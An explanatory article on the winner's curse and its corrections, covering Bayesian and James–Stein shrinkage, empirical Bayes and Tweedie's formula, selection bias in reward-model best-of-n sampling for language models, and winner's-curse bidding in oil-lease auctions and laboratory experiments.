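# Winner's curse corrections, Bayesian shrinkage and pessimistic reward estimation in language model training

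## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high

The winner's curse is the tendency of an estimate to be too high when it was selected for being high. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value, but the effect occurs wherever people rank options by imperfect measurements and take the top one. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs, and a treatment that looks best in a small early trial will probably look less impressive in a larger one. Statisticians, economists, decision analysts and geneticists developed corrections from the 1950s onward, often independently. Since 2022, language model researchers have developed similar corrections, because their training methods also select whatever an imperfect score ranks highest.

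### Three options worth nothing

Suppose that three options each have a true value μ of zero, and an analyst who does not know this estimates each of them. Each estimate V is the true value plus noise, which is independent across estimates and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest V. Over many repetitions, that estimate averages 0.85, although the option's true value is zero.

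The example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), whose title names the effect when a single decision maker picks the best-looking option. The 0.85 is the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. It scales with the noise, so for three equally good options with a noise of $10 million, it is $8.5 million.

The highest of n independent estimates lies below a value v only if all n of them do. If each does so with probability F(v), the highest does so with probability F(v)^n. Raising F to the power n shifts the distribution to the right. For three standard normal estimates, the mean of the highest is 3/(2√π), or about 0.846.

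The highest estimate tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. Over many repetitions, the first option comes out on top a third of the time, and its noise in those repetitions averages +0.85. In the other two thirds, its noise averages −0.42. The weighted average is zero, so the estimate of the first option is unbiased, as are the other two. Looking only at winners introduces bias because it discards the repetitions in which each option's noise was mostly negative.

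A general proof takes two inequalities, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Call the selected option s and the truly best option b. The estimate of s is at least as high as the estimate of b, or the analyst would have taken b. The true value of b is at least as high as the true value of s, since b is the best. Subtracting true values from estimates therefore gives

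V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because the noise does not affect which option is truly best. The left-hand side, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. The argument requires only that every estimate is unbiased before the selection, so it also holds when the noise is not normal or independent.

Regression to the mean is an older name for the same effect. The student with the best grade on a first exam usually does a little worse on the second, because the first grade reflected both ability and luck, and only ability carries over. Likewise, if the analyst made a fresh estimate of the winning option, it would average zero, while the original averaged 0.85.

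### How the excess grows with the number of options

With more options, noise is more likely to produce an extreme estimate. The table compares the average highest of n estimates with the usual approximation, √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. It assumes that all true values are zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Options (n) | Average highest estimate | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
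| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws. The entry for 100 is half of that, because the distribution is symmetric and the maximum therefore accounts for half the range. The last three rows come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014).

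The rough formula is really an upper bound, and an appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) derives it in a few lines. Take any positive number δ. By Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms), the average maximum is at most 1/δ times the logarithm of the average of exp(δ × maximum). The exponential of the maximum is one term in the sum of all n exponentials, so it cannot exceed that sum. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, each exponential averages exp(σ²δ²/2). Putting these together, the average maximum is at most

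(ln n)/δ + σ²δ/2,

and the choice δ = √(2 ln n)/σ makes this as small as possible, at σ√(2 ln n). The derivation nowhere uses independence, so the bound also holds when the errors are correlated.

The formula √(2 ln n) overestimates the excess. DasGupta and colleagues recommend dropping it unless n is "fantastically large" and instead using the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability of about 0.56/n. At n = 50, their replacement gives 2.28 and √(2 ln n) gives 2.80, while the true value is 2.25. The rough formula does correctly show that the excess grows slowly and without limit. Going from a hundred options to a million does not quite double the excess.

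### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Selecting on noisy estimates can do harm through two kinds of error. The forecast error is the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value. The choice error is the value lost by not choosing the best option. When three options are all worth zero, the forecast error is at its worst, but the choice error is zero because no option was better than the one chosen.

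Both appear together when the three true values are −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a noise of 1. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which replaced the results of their 2006 simulation because of a programming error.

| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
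| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1, the decision maker misses the best option about a quarter of the time, and each miss loses 1 or 2 units of true value. The forecast is too high by 0.54 on average across all choices, right and wrong. Both the misses and the overestimate shrink as the options move apart, because noise rarely reverses a large difference.

In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) treats the curse as purely a forecasting problem. He considers a plan for several possible situations, in each of which the decision maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher estimated payoff. Those may be the best decisions the data allow, but anyone who adds up the winning estimates to value the whole plan will overvalue it. A firm that budgets from that total will expect more money than it receives.

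Gelman's description fits when all the estimates are equally noisy. Suppose that true values vary from option to option around a mean m with variance τ², and that each estimate adds noise of variance σ². The distribution of true values before anyone sees an estimate is the prior. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the average true value among options with a given estimate V, called the posterior mean, is

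m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

The formula pulls each estimate toward m, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. Statisticians call this shrinkage. When every option has the same prior and the same σ², the fraction in brackets is the same for all of them. With m = 0 and τ² = σ², estimates of 2.0 and 1.5 become 1.0 and 0.75. Their ranking doesn't change, so the decision maker chooses the same option but expects half as much from it.

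When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest can also mean picking a worse option. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that explains Smith and Winkler's paper, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One is labelled 50, and that estimate is almost exact. The estimates on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine hold 45 coins. Someone who takes the box labelled 60 gets 15 coins fewer than the label predicts and about 5 fewer than the box labelled 50 holds. Both errors occur because the noisiest boxes are the most likely to show the highest number.

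Shrinkage can correct the choice here, but only with a suitable prior, which has to be chosen or estimated. The noise on the nine boxes has a variance of about 66. Under a prior centred on 45 coins with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate for the box marked 60 falls to about 49, below the nearly exact box. If the same prior is centred on 48, the box marked 60 stays ahead at about 51, so the choice is still wrong.

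### Reward models and best-of-n

A language model produces text by repeatedly sampling the next word or word fragment, so one prompt can lead to many responses. Developers want the good ones, but they cannot pay people to judge every possible response, so they train a second model to predict people's judgements.

The process begins with comparisons. Developers take a prompt, have the language model write two responses, and ask a person which is better. After collecting many such pairs they train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response as its input and gives a single number as its output. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference between two scores into a probability: the chance that people prefer response A to response B is

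1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. The rule uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The score is an estimate of the true value r, which is how good the response is by the standard the developers care about.

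In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to score well. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After many rounds the model's output can drift far from ordinary text, into regions where the reward model had few comparisons to learn from. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximize becomes the average of

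score − β × ln(probability of the response now / probability under the reference model).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name, and β controls the penalty's strength. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, an extra point of score makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, whether the point reflects quality or error.

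Best-of-n skips the second round of training. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is the same selection problem as in the three-option example, with responses as the options. If 100 responses were equally good and their scores carried independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score would overstate that response's quality by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise on average.

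Real responses differ in quality, which makes the selection worth doing. Suppose true value and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, so that scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 100 scores then averages 3.55 above the mean, and by the shrinkage formula half of that, 1.77, is true value. The top score is therefore far too high as a forecast, but the average quality of the chosen response keeps rising as the number of responses grows. Normal noise of equal size cannot by itself produce overoptimization, in which the score being optimized still rises while a more trusted score falls.

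### Noise and shared error

A trained reward model gives a response the same score every time. Its error on that response is noise to the extent that another reward model, trained on a fresh sample of comparisons from a different random starting point, would make a different error. Shared error repeats across estimates or models, so averaging or repeating them does not remove it. For example, if most of the people making the comparisons favor longer answers, every reward model that learns from them will tend to overrate length.

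Selecting the highest estimate adds no bias when every option has the same error, because the error moves all the estimates together and doesn't affect which is highest. Smith and Winkler, in a passage that Ben-Haim reproduces, consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If both options always have the same error, as when two plans for an oil field rest on one guess about the oil in the ground, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the expected disappointment is zero.

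A reward model's bias toward length can change which response scores highest, because it raises some scores more than others. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and each model's scores contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a shared error, also with a standard deviation of 1, that varies between responses but is the same in every model. The highest score from a single model is too high by 3.55 on average. Averaging 25 models cuts the noise to a fifth, which would reduce the excess to 0.50 if there were no shared error. With the shared error, the excess falls only to 2.56, and adding more models cannot bring it below 2.51. Comparing the models doesn't reveal the shared error either, because if all 25 overrate a long answer by the same amount, their scores for it differ only by the noise.

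## Shrinkage estimators from 1956 and what they promise about selected estimates

The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the options' true values vary, which an analyst seldom knows in advance. Two 1956 papers from the same Berkeley symposium addressed this problem. Stein, in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that shrinkage can lower the expected total error of three or more estimates even when the analyst knows nothing about the true values. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, proposed learning the distribution of true values from the estimates themselves.

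### The normal case

Suppose a seed company tests new wheat varieties. Their true yields follow a normal distribution with mean m = 50 and standard deviation τ = 6. A field trial measures each yield with normal noise of standard deviation σ = 8. One variety has a measured yield of V = 75.

By Bayes's theorem, the probability density of a true yield μ after the trial is proportional to its density before the trial multiplied by the density of the result V if μ were the true yield. Leaving out constants, that product is

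exp(−(μ − m)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(V − μ)²/(2σ²)).

The two exponents add up to a quadratic in μ, so the product is another normal curve, with its mean at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives

(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ².

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean, the same shrinkage formula as before:

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

For the wheat, the fraction in brackets is 36/(36 + 64), or 0.36. The variety measured 25 above the mean of 50, and 0.36 of that distance is 9, so its posterior mean is 59. The posterior variance is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), which makes the standard deviation 4.8. A true yield of 75 is possible but would lie more than three standard deviations above the posterior mean.

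### Three or more means at once

Stein's result does not assume a prior. It concerns p true values and one unbiased estimate of each, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The usual practice is to report each estimate unchanged, which gives an average total squared error of p. With one or two true values, any rule that has a lower average error for some sets of true values has a higher one for others. Stein proved that with three or more, another rule has a lower average total error whatever the true values are.

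Stein argued informally that because the noise has variance 1, each squared estimate exceeds the squared true value by 1 on average. The sum of the p squared estimates therefore exceeds the sum of the squared true values by p on average. With many estimates the excess is almost certain, so the analyst knows that the estimates as a group lie too far from zero. The same argument works for any reference point that the analyst picks before seeing the data. Stein had been convinced that nothing could beat the usual practice, and he thanked the statisticians John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to break down that conviction.

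In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule. Let S be the sum of the squared estimates, and multiply every estimate by 1 − b/S for some number b. Expanding the square gives an average total error of

p − 2b × average of [Σ(estimate − true value) × estimate / S] + b² × average of (1/S).

James and Stein proved that the average in the middle term equals p − 2 times the average of 1/S. The total is therefore

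p − [2b(p − 2) − b²] × average of (1/S),

and b = p − 2 makes it as small as possible, at p − (p − 2)² × average of (1/S). Since 1/S is always positive, the rule beats the usual practice for every set of true values once p is at least three. With two, the best b is zero and the rule changes nothing. The gain is largest when all the true values sit exactly at the reference point. The total error is then 2, however many estimates there are, and it rises toward p as the true values move away.

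### Eighteen batters

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, showed that the James–Stein rule is the normal shrinkage formula with an estimated fraction. If the noise has variance 1, the formula removes 1/(1 + τ²) of each estimate's distance from m. An analyst who doesn't know τ² can estimate this fraction from the spread of the estimates, which reflects both τ² and the noise. For k estimates, with S now the sum of their squared distances from m, (k − 2)/S averages exactly 1/(1 + τ²). Substituting it for the fraction in the formula gives the James–Stein rule.

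Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 major league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (hits divided by official turns at bat) over his first 45 turns of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. They transformed the averages so that the noise had a variance of about 1, then shrank each toward the group's average, which they also computed from the data. The early averages varied only slightly more than luck alone would explain, so the rule removed 79% of each player's distance from the group average.

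| Player | First 45 at bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, which were closer for 15 of the 18 players. Both the winner's curse and its correction are visible in the four players with the highest early averages, who batted .367 on average in the early games and .286 afterward, while their shrunken estimates averaged .284.

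For Roberto Clemente, the player with the highest early average, shrinkage did slightly worse than no correction. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as an extreme case, because other seasons had shown him to be an exceptional hitter. James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error over all the estimates, but someone who picks the highest estimate cares about the error in that one. Stein had already warned that a lower total must come with a larger expected error for some individual true values. If one true value lies far from the reference point and the rest lie on it, the expected squared error of the estimate for the distant value can reach about p/4, against 1 without shrinkage. He added that if the loss is the largest single error, shrinkage may help little or not at all.

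Efron and Morris's remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. One version moved each estimate by at most 0.68 standard deviations of the noise, which put Clemente at .351, very near his later average of .346. It cut the worst expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected saving in total error. On these data, the total error was slightly higher than with full shrinkage because several other players needed a large correction.

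Shrinkage left the players in the same order because their averages were about equally noisy. Efron and Morris's second example used blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 36 cities in El Salvador. The samples differed in size, and shrinkage did change the order. The top city had 29% more cases than its age distribution predicted, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second had 21% more, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the first figure to 3.5% and the second to 19%, and the top city fell to twelfth.

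### Learning the prior from the estimates

Robbins wanted a method that would work for a prior of any shape. He imagined an analyst who repeatedly faces the same estimation problem, with true values drawn from one unknown distribution. The past estimates then carry information about that distribution, even if the analyst never learns the true values. Robbins called this approach empirical Bayes.

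His first case was counts of rare events. Suppose that each driver has a personal accident rate, that rates vary between drivers in some unknown way, and that a driver with rate λ has x accidents in a year with the Poisson probability e^(−λ)λ^x/x!. The posterior mean of λ is the average of λ weighted by these probabilities. Multiplying the Poisson probability of x by λ gives x + 1 times the Poisson probability of x + 1, so the posterior mean is

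(x + 1) × (share of drivers with x + 1 accidents)/(share of drivers with x accidents).

Anyone with the records can count both shares. If 800 of 1,000 drivers had no accident and 140 had one, the estimated rate for an accident-free driver is 140/800, or 0.175 a year, even though that driver had none. Robbins also calculated how much a prior can reduce error. When the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, the posterior mean has one eleventh of the raw count's average squared error. In that case, a count of 21 gives an estimate of 11.

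Robbins ended his examples with a related formula that he credited to the statistician M. C. K. Tweedie. Its best-known version applies to normal noise. Write z for an estimate, g(μ) for the unknown prior, and p(z) for the density of estimates across all options. That density adds up the contributions of every possible true value:

p(z) = ∫ g(μ) × φ(z − μ) dμ,

where φ is the normal density with variance σ². Differentiating φ(z − μ) with respect to z multiplies it by (μ − z)/σ². The slope of p is therefore

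p′(z) = ∫ g(μ) × φ(z − μ) × (μ − z)/σ² dμ.

Dividing by p(z) turns the weights g(μ)φ(z − μ) into posterior probabilities, so the right-hand side becomes the posterior mean of μ, minus z, divided by σ². The left-hand side becomes p′(z)/p(z), which is the slope of log p(z). Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

posterior mean = z + σ² × slope of log p(z).

The prior enters the final line only through p(z), which an analyst with thousands of estimates can measure from their histogram without writing down a prior. The formula does require normal noise of known variance. If the histogram is falling at z, more options lie just below z than just above it, so z is more likely to be a lower value with upward noise than a higher value with downward noise, and the correction is negative. For the wheat, the estimates have a normal density with mean 50 and variance 100, so the slope of log p at 75 is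 −25/100. Multiplying by the noise variance of 64 gives a correction of −16, and the posterior mean is 59 as before.

### Why a posterior mean needs no further correction for selection

The winner's excess grows with the number of options, and classical statistics requires an allowance for selection. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994) that Bayesian statistics requires none, because the posterior distribution of a quantity is the same whether the analyst chose that quantity in advance or after seeing the data.

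The estimates determine which variety of wheat came out highest, so a company that has all the estimates learns nothing more from being told that variety 37 won. The average true yield of variety 37 given those estimates is therefore its ordinary posterior mean. This holds for every possible set of estimates and every possible winner, so the winner's true yield minus its posterior mean averages zero over repeated trials. The argument works for any selection made from the data, such as all varieties with estimated yields above 70, and it is why Smith and Winkler recommend posterior means to decision makers.

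If the true yields and the noise are independent across varieties, variety 37's posterior mean depends only on its own estimate and the prior. A variety that measured 75 has a posterior mean of 59 whether it was the only one in the trial or the best of a hundred. The winning estimate is usually higher in a larger trial, and the formula corrects for this by subtracting more, since it removes 64% of the estimate's distance from the prior mean.

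Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this by simulation. He drew ten true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added noise of variance 4, which gives a shrinkage fraction of 0.2. In 500 runs he kept one of the ten options at random, and in another 500 he kept the one with the highest estimate. The options selected for their estimates had higher estimates and higher true values than the random ones, but the relation between estimate and true value was nearly the same in both groups. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the selected ones.

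The raw estimates in that simulation are unbiased, so the need to shrink them can be puzzling. In a comment on another paper, Senn (2008) explains that an unbiased estimate equals the true value on average when the true value is given, but this does not imply that the true value equals the estimate on average when the estimate is given. He compares making that inference to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European.

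### When the prior is too wide

All of this holds only if the prior matches the spread of the true values. If the seed company assumes a standard deviation of 20 instead of the correct 6, it keeps 86% of each estimate's distance from the mean instead of 36%.

| Varieties tested | Average highest estimate | Average true yield of the winner | Winner's average posterior mean, prior too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
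| 10 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| 10,000 | 88.5 | 63.9 | 83.2 |

With the correct prior, the winner's posterior mean would equal its true yield on average in every row. With the wide prior, it is 8 too high for 10 varieties and 19 too high for 10,000, so the error depends on the number of varieties. A prior that is too narrow makes the estimate too low. With a standard deviation of 3, the variety that measured 75 would get a posterior mean of 53, about 6 too low.

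Analysts often choose a wide prior because they want the data to determine the estimate. With a prior standard deviation of 60, the estimate of 75 becomes 74.6, practically the uncorrected figure that classical statisticians reject. Dawid's paradox is that the Bayesian argument appears to justify the same number. It does so only if the company's varieties really differ that much, in which case the highest estimate would barely exaggerate. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines concludes that a supposedly uninformative prior carries important information once selection is involved, because it assigns high probability to true values for which selection hardly matters.

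Senn argues in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012) that priors that are vague about a particular true value are "infinitely informative about themselves." Someone who states a normal prior with a given mean and variance claims to know the whole distribution of true values. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn drew samples of true values from such a prior and found that even 100 draws gave a poor picture of its shape. A person who already knows the whole distribution learns almost nothing about it from nine other treatments in an experiment, and so can ignore them.

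Few analysts know that much, so Senn's 2008 paper lets the mean of the prior be uncertain too. Chemists often test drug compounds in families with similar structures, some of which may be more active than others. In his example, the total prior variance is 1, the prior mean is 0, and the noise variance is 0.5. One compound measures 3 and the others in its family average 1. If family membership is uninformative, the posterior mean for that compound is 2. For a family of 100, Senn's formula gives 1.01 if compounds in the same family are all equally active, because the compound's higher result must then be noise. If 80% of the prior variance lies within families, it gives 2.21, because the other results show that this family is more active than average. The answer depends on the compound's own estimate, the average of the rest and the assumed structure of the prior, but not on whether the compound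 ranked first.

Dawid commented on Senn's 2013 post that selection can make a Bayesian result much more dependent on the choice of prior, and that a convenient prior may lead to conclusions nobody should believe.

### Ten options or ten measurements of one

Senn also describes a case in which an analyst with a correct prior must still allow for selection. A scientist takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. The ten averages share one true value and differ only through noise. Someone who treats the reported figure as an ordinary estimate from 20 measurements will overrate the treatment, because the other nine averages are also evidence about it. The proper posterior uses all 200 measurements or, if only the highest average is available, accounts for how the scientist chose it.

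García Rasines, following Daniel Yekutieli, illustrates the difference with a university that admits students whose exam grades exceed a threshold. To estimate the average ability of everyone who took the exam from the admitted students' grades alone, the university must correct for the missing low grades. If it wants to estimate each admitted student's ability, the ordinary posterior mean is right, because each student has their own true ability and selection by grade favors abler students.

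### Estimating the prior from thousands of cases

The accuracy of a posterior mean depends on its prior, so statisticians with many estimates now often infer the prior from the data. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, proposed fitting a smooth curve to the histogram of estimates and applying Tweedie's formula to the largest ones. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists have since adapted this method. In one of Efron's examples, which García Rasines reproduces, 5,000 true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the noise has variance 1, and the task is to estimate the true values behind the 100 highest results. Efron sorts the estimates into bins and fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the logarithm of their density.

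Very high true values are more likely under an exponential prior than under a normal one, because the exponential has a longer upper tail. At an estimate of 6, the slope of log p is almost exactly −1, and Tweedie's formula gives a posterior mean of 5.0. A normal prior with the same mean and variance would give 3.5 because its shape is wrong. This error is largest for the highest estimates, which are the ones people select.

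A fitted curve can capture the shape, but only about 20 of the 5,000 estimates would exceed 6, so few data points determine the slope where the correction is most needed. Hayashi (2025), who extends Efron's method, notes that placing a further prior on the prior doesn't remove the difficulty, because the results depend strongly on both choices. Efron also raises the question of which other cases are relevant enough to help supply the prior. Clemente's early average looked like a lucky start when Efron and Morris grouped him with 17 other players, but a group of hitters with records like his would have pulled it down much less.

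## Oil leases and bid shading, 1971 to 2002

Stein and Robbins corrected estimates of many quantities at once. In an auction for an offshore oil lease, several companies each estimate a single unknown quantity, the value of the oil and gas under a tract of seabed. Economists call this a common-value auction because the prize is worth the same to every bidder, although nobody knows how much when bidding. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them. Kagel and Levin (2001) point out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that most auctions have elements of both. For example, someone bidding for a painting may want to enjoy it and also to resell it later.

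The United States government sells offshore leases by sealed bid. Each company submits one secret bid for a tract, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Because of the winner's curse, a company that bids its full estimate will lose money on average. The remedy is bid shading, or bidding less than one's estimate.

### Low returns in the Gulf of Mexico

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, made this argument in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) quotes their account of the industry's record in the Gulf of Mexico. Several major companies had reviewed their results there and found plenty of oil and gas, but lower returns than they had intended. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper, the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union."

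Capen and his colleagues argued that companies tended to win the tracts they had overvalued and lose the ones they had undervalued. Estimates that were accurate on average therefore did not protect them from overpaying. *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) later supported this claim with a formal model and extended it well beyond oil leases.

The engineers had used their own bidding model since the 1960s. Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that the model treated estimates as lognormal, so that errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it, and simulated many sales to find the expected result of a bid. Multiplicative errors make the winner's curse severe. Suppose that each estimate is unbiased and that the logarithm of the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.69, so that one standard deviation doubles or halves an estimate. The highest of four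 estimates then averages about 1.8 times the true value, and the highest of ten about 2.5 times.

They advised a company to bid a fraction of its estimate, and a lower fraction when it is less sure of that estimate, when its rivals know more than it does, or when more than a few rivals are bidding. They wrote that a company that beats two or three others may feel pleased, but one that beats 50 should feel "ill."

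Among serious competitors for the same tract, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler comments that these figures are consistent with a winner's curse but do not prove that anyone bid irrationally. Companies that shade their bids correctly will still bid very different amounts if their estimates of a tract's value differ widely.

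Thaler also separates two meanings of "winner's curse". The winner may lose money by paying more than the prize is worth, or may make a smaller profit than it estimated. The smaller profit is an expected disappointment, which selection causes whenever estimates are noisy. Losses happen only if bidders fail to shade their bids enough, and most auction experiments tried to measure these losses.

### Bidding as if one's own estimate were the highest

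Kagel and Levin credit the economist Robert Wilson with the first equilibrium solution for this kind of auction, in 1977, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber with generalizing it in 1982. In an equilibrium, no bidder can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In this solution, each bidder values the prize as if their own estimate were the highest. They cannot know whether it is before the bids are opened, but if someone else has a higher estimate, that person will win and the bidder will pay nothing. The bid therefore matters only when the bidder's estimate is the highest.

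Kagel and Levin use a case simple enough to solve exactly. The true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range. Each of n bidders receives a private signal that is equally likely to lie anywhere within a known distance ε of the true value. If ε is $12, a bidder with a signal of $100 knows that the prize is worth between $88 and $112. Based on this signal alone, the prize's expected value is $100.

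The n signals divide an interval of width 2ε into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length, 2ε/(n + 1). The highest signal lies one gap below the top of the interval, so on average it exceeds the true value by

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This average error is the same for every true value, and all true values in the range are equally likely, so a bidder can simply subtract it. If the highest signal is x, the expected value of the prize is

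x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With four bidders the correction is 60% of ε, and with seven it is 75%. The correction grows because a signal higher than six rivals' signals is much more likely to be a large overestimate than a signal higher than only one rival's.

Bidders who subtract only this correction will break even on average. To make a profit they must bid less, and they risk little by doing so, since losing an auction at the break-even price costs them nothing. In equilibrium they subtract a further strategic discount of 2ε/(n + 1), which brings the bid to x − ε. For ε = $12, the correction and the discount are as follows.

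| Bidders (n) | Correction for having the highest signal | Strategic discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.00 | $8.00 | $12.00 |
| 4 | $7.20 | $4.80 | $12.00 |
| 7 | $9.00 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| 20 | $10.86 | $1.14 | $12.00 |

If all the rivals bid their own signals minus ε, a bidder with signal x does best to bid x − ε too. No rival then bids above the true value. The gap between the true value and the bidder's own bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ε, and the chance of winning falls from 100% to zero as the gap widens. A higher bid would shift the whole range of gaps downward, replacing gaps near 2ε, where the bidder hardly ever wins, with negative gaps, where the bidder always wins and loses money. A lower bid would give up gaps near zero, where the bidder almost always wins and makes a small profit. The formula x − ε is a close approximation for signals well away from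 both ends of the range of possible values. Near either end, the limit of the range gives bidders extra information about the true value, and the formula no longer applies.

More rivals therefore increase the correction for selection, but they also force bidders to accept a smaller profit. In this example the two effects cancel, but a fixed rule of thumb still fails as the number of bidders grows. If everyone shades by $6, the winner on average makes $2 with two bidders, loses $1.20 with four, and loses $3 with seven.

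Unlike the posterior mean of a wheat variety, a bidder's correction for selection depends on the number of bidders, n, because all n signals measure the same true value. The lower signals are therefore also evidence about that value, as the lower results are in Senn's example of ten averages from one treatment. Bidders cannot see the other signals, so each has to allow for them by assuming that those signals are lower than their own.

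### Jars of coins and paid auctions

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran the first experiment, reported in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*. They asked 419 business students in 12 classes to bid on jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8.00, which the students did not know. Each class took part in four auctions, with stated group sizes of 4 to 26. The students also estimated the value of each jar, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate.

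The students' estimates averaged $5.13, well below the true value of $8, which should have protected the winners. The winning bids nevertheless averaged $10.01, an average loss of $2.01. In 26 of the 48 auctions, the average winning bid was above $8. Bazerman and Samuelson calculated these averages over every group of the stated size that could be formed from the class, rather than dividing the students into actual groups.

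The students bid well below their estimates, but they did not bid less when told they had more rivals. The average winning bid rose by about 18 cents for each additional bidder. Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledged that a few grossly inflated bids strongly influenced the averages. The students also received no results until the experiment was over, so they could not learn from their losses.

Kagel, Levin and their colleagues gave bidders that chance. They used the design with signals within ε of the true value, gave each participant a starting cash balance, and removed anyone who went bankrupt. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids and signals, the true value and the winner's profit or loss. Participants could always avoid losses by bidding their signal minus ε, which the experimenters calculated for them.

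Most bidders were not so cautious. The published version of *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) reports the first nine auctions in each of 11 experiments with inexperienced bidders. Bidders lost money on average in ten of the experiments, and about 40% of the participants went bankrupt. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) tested people who had already been in at least one such experiment. In the table, a bid is too high if it exceeds the expected value of the prize given that the bidder has the highest signal.

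| Participants | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium prediction | Winning bids that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | −$2.57 | $1.90 | 82% |
| Experienced, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| Experienced, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

Experienced bidders made money in small groups but lost it in large ones, because they bid more aggressively when they had more rivals. They had apparently learned how much to shade their bids in a familiar setting without learning why shading was necessary.

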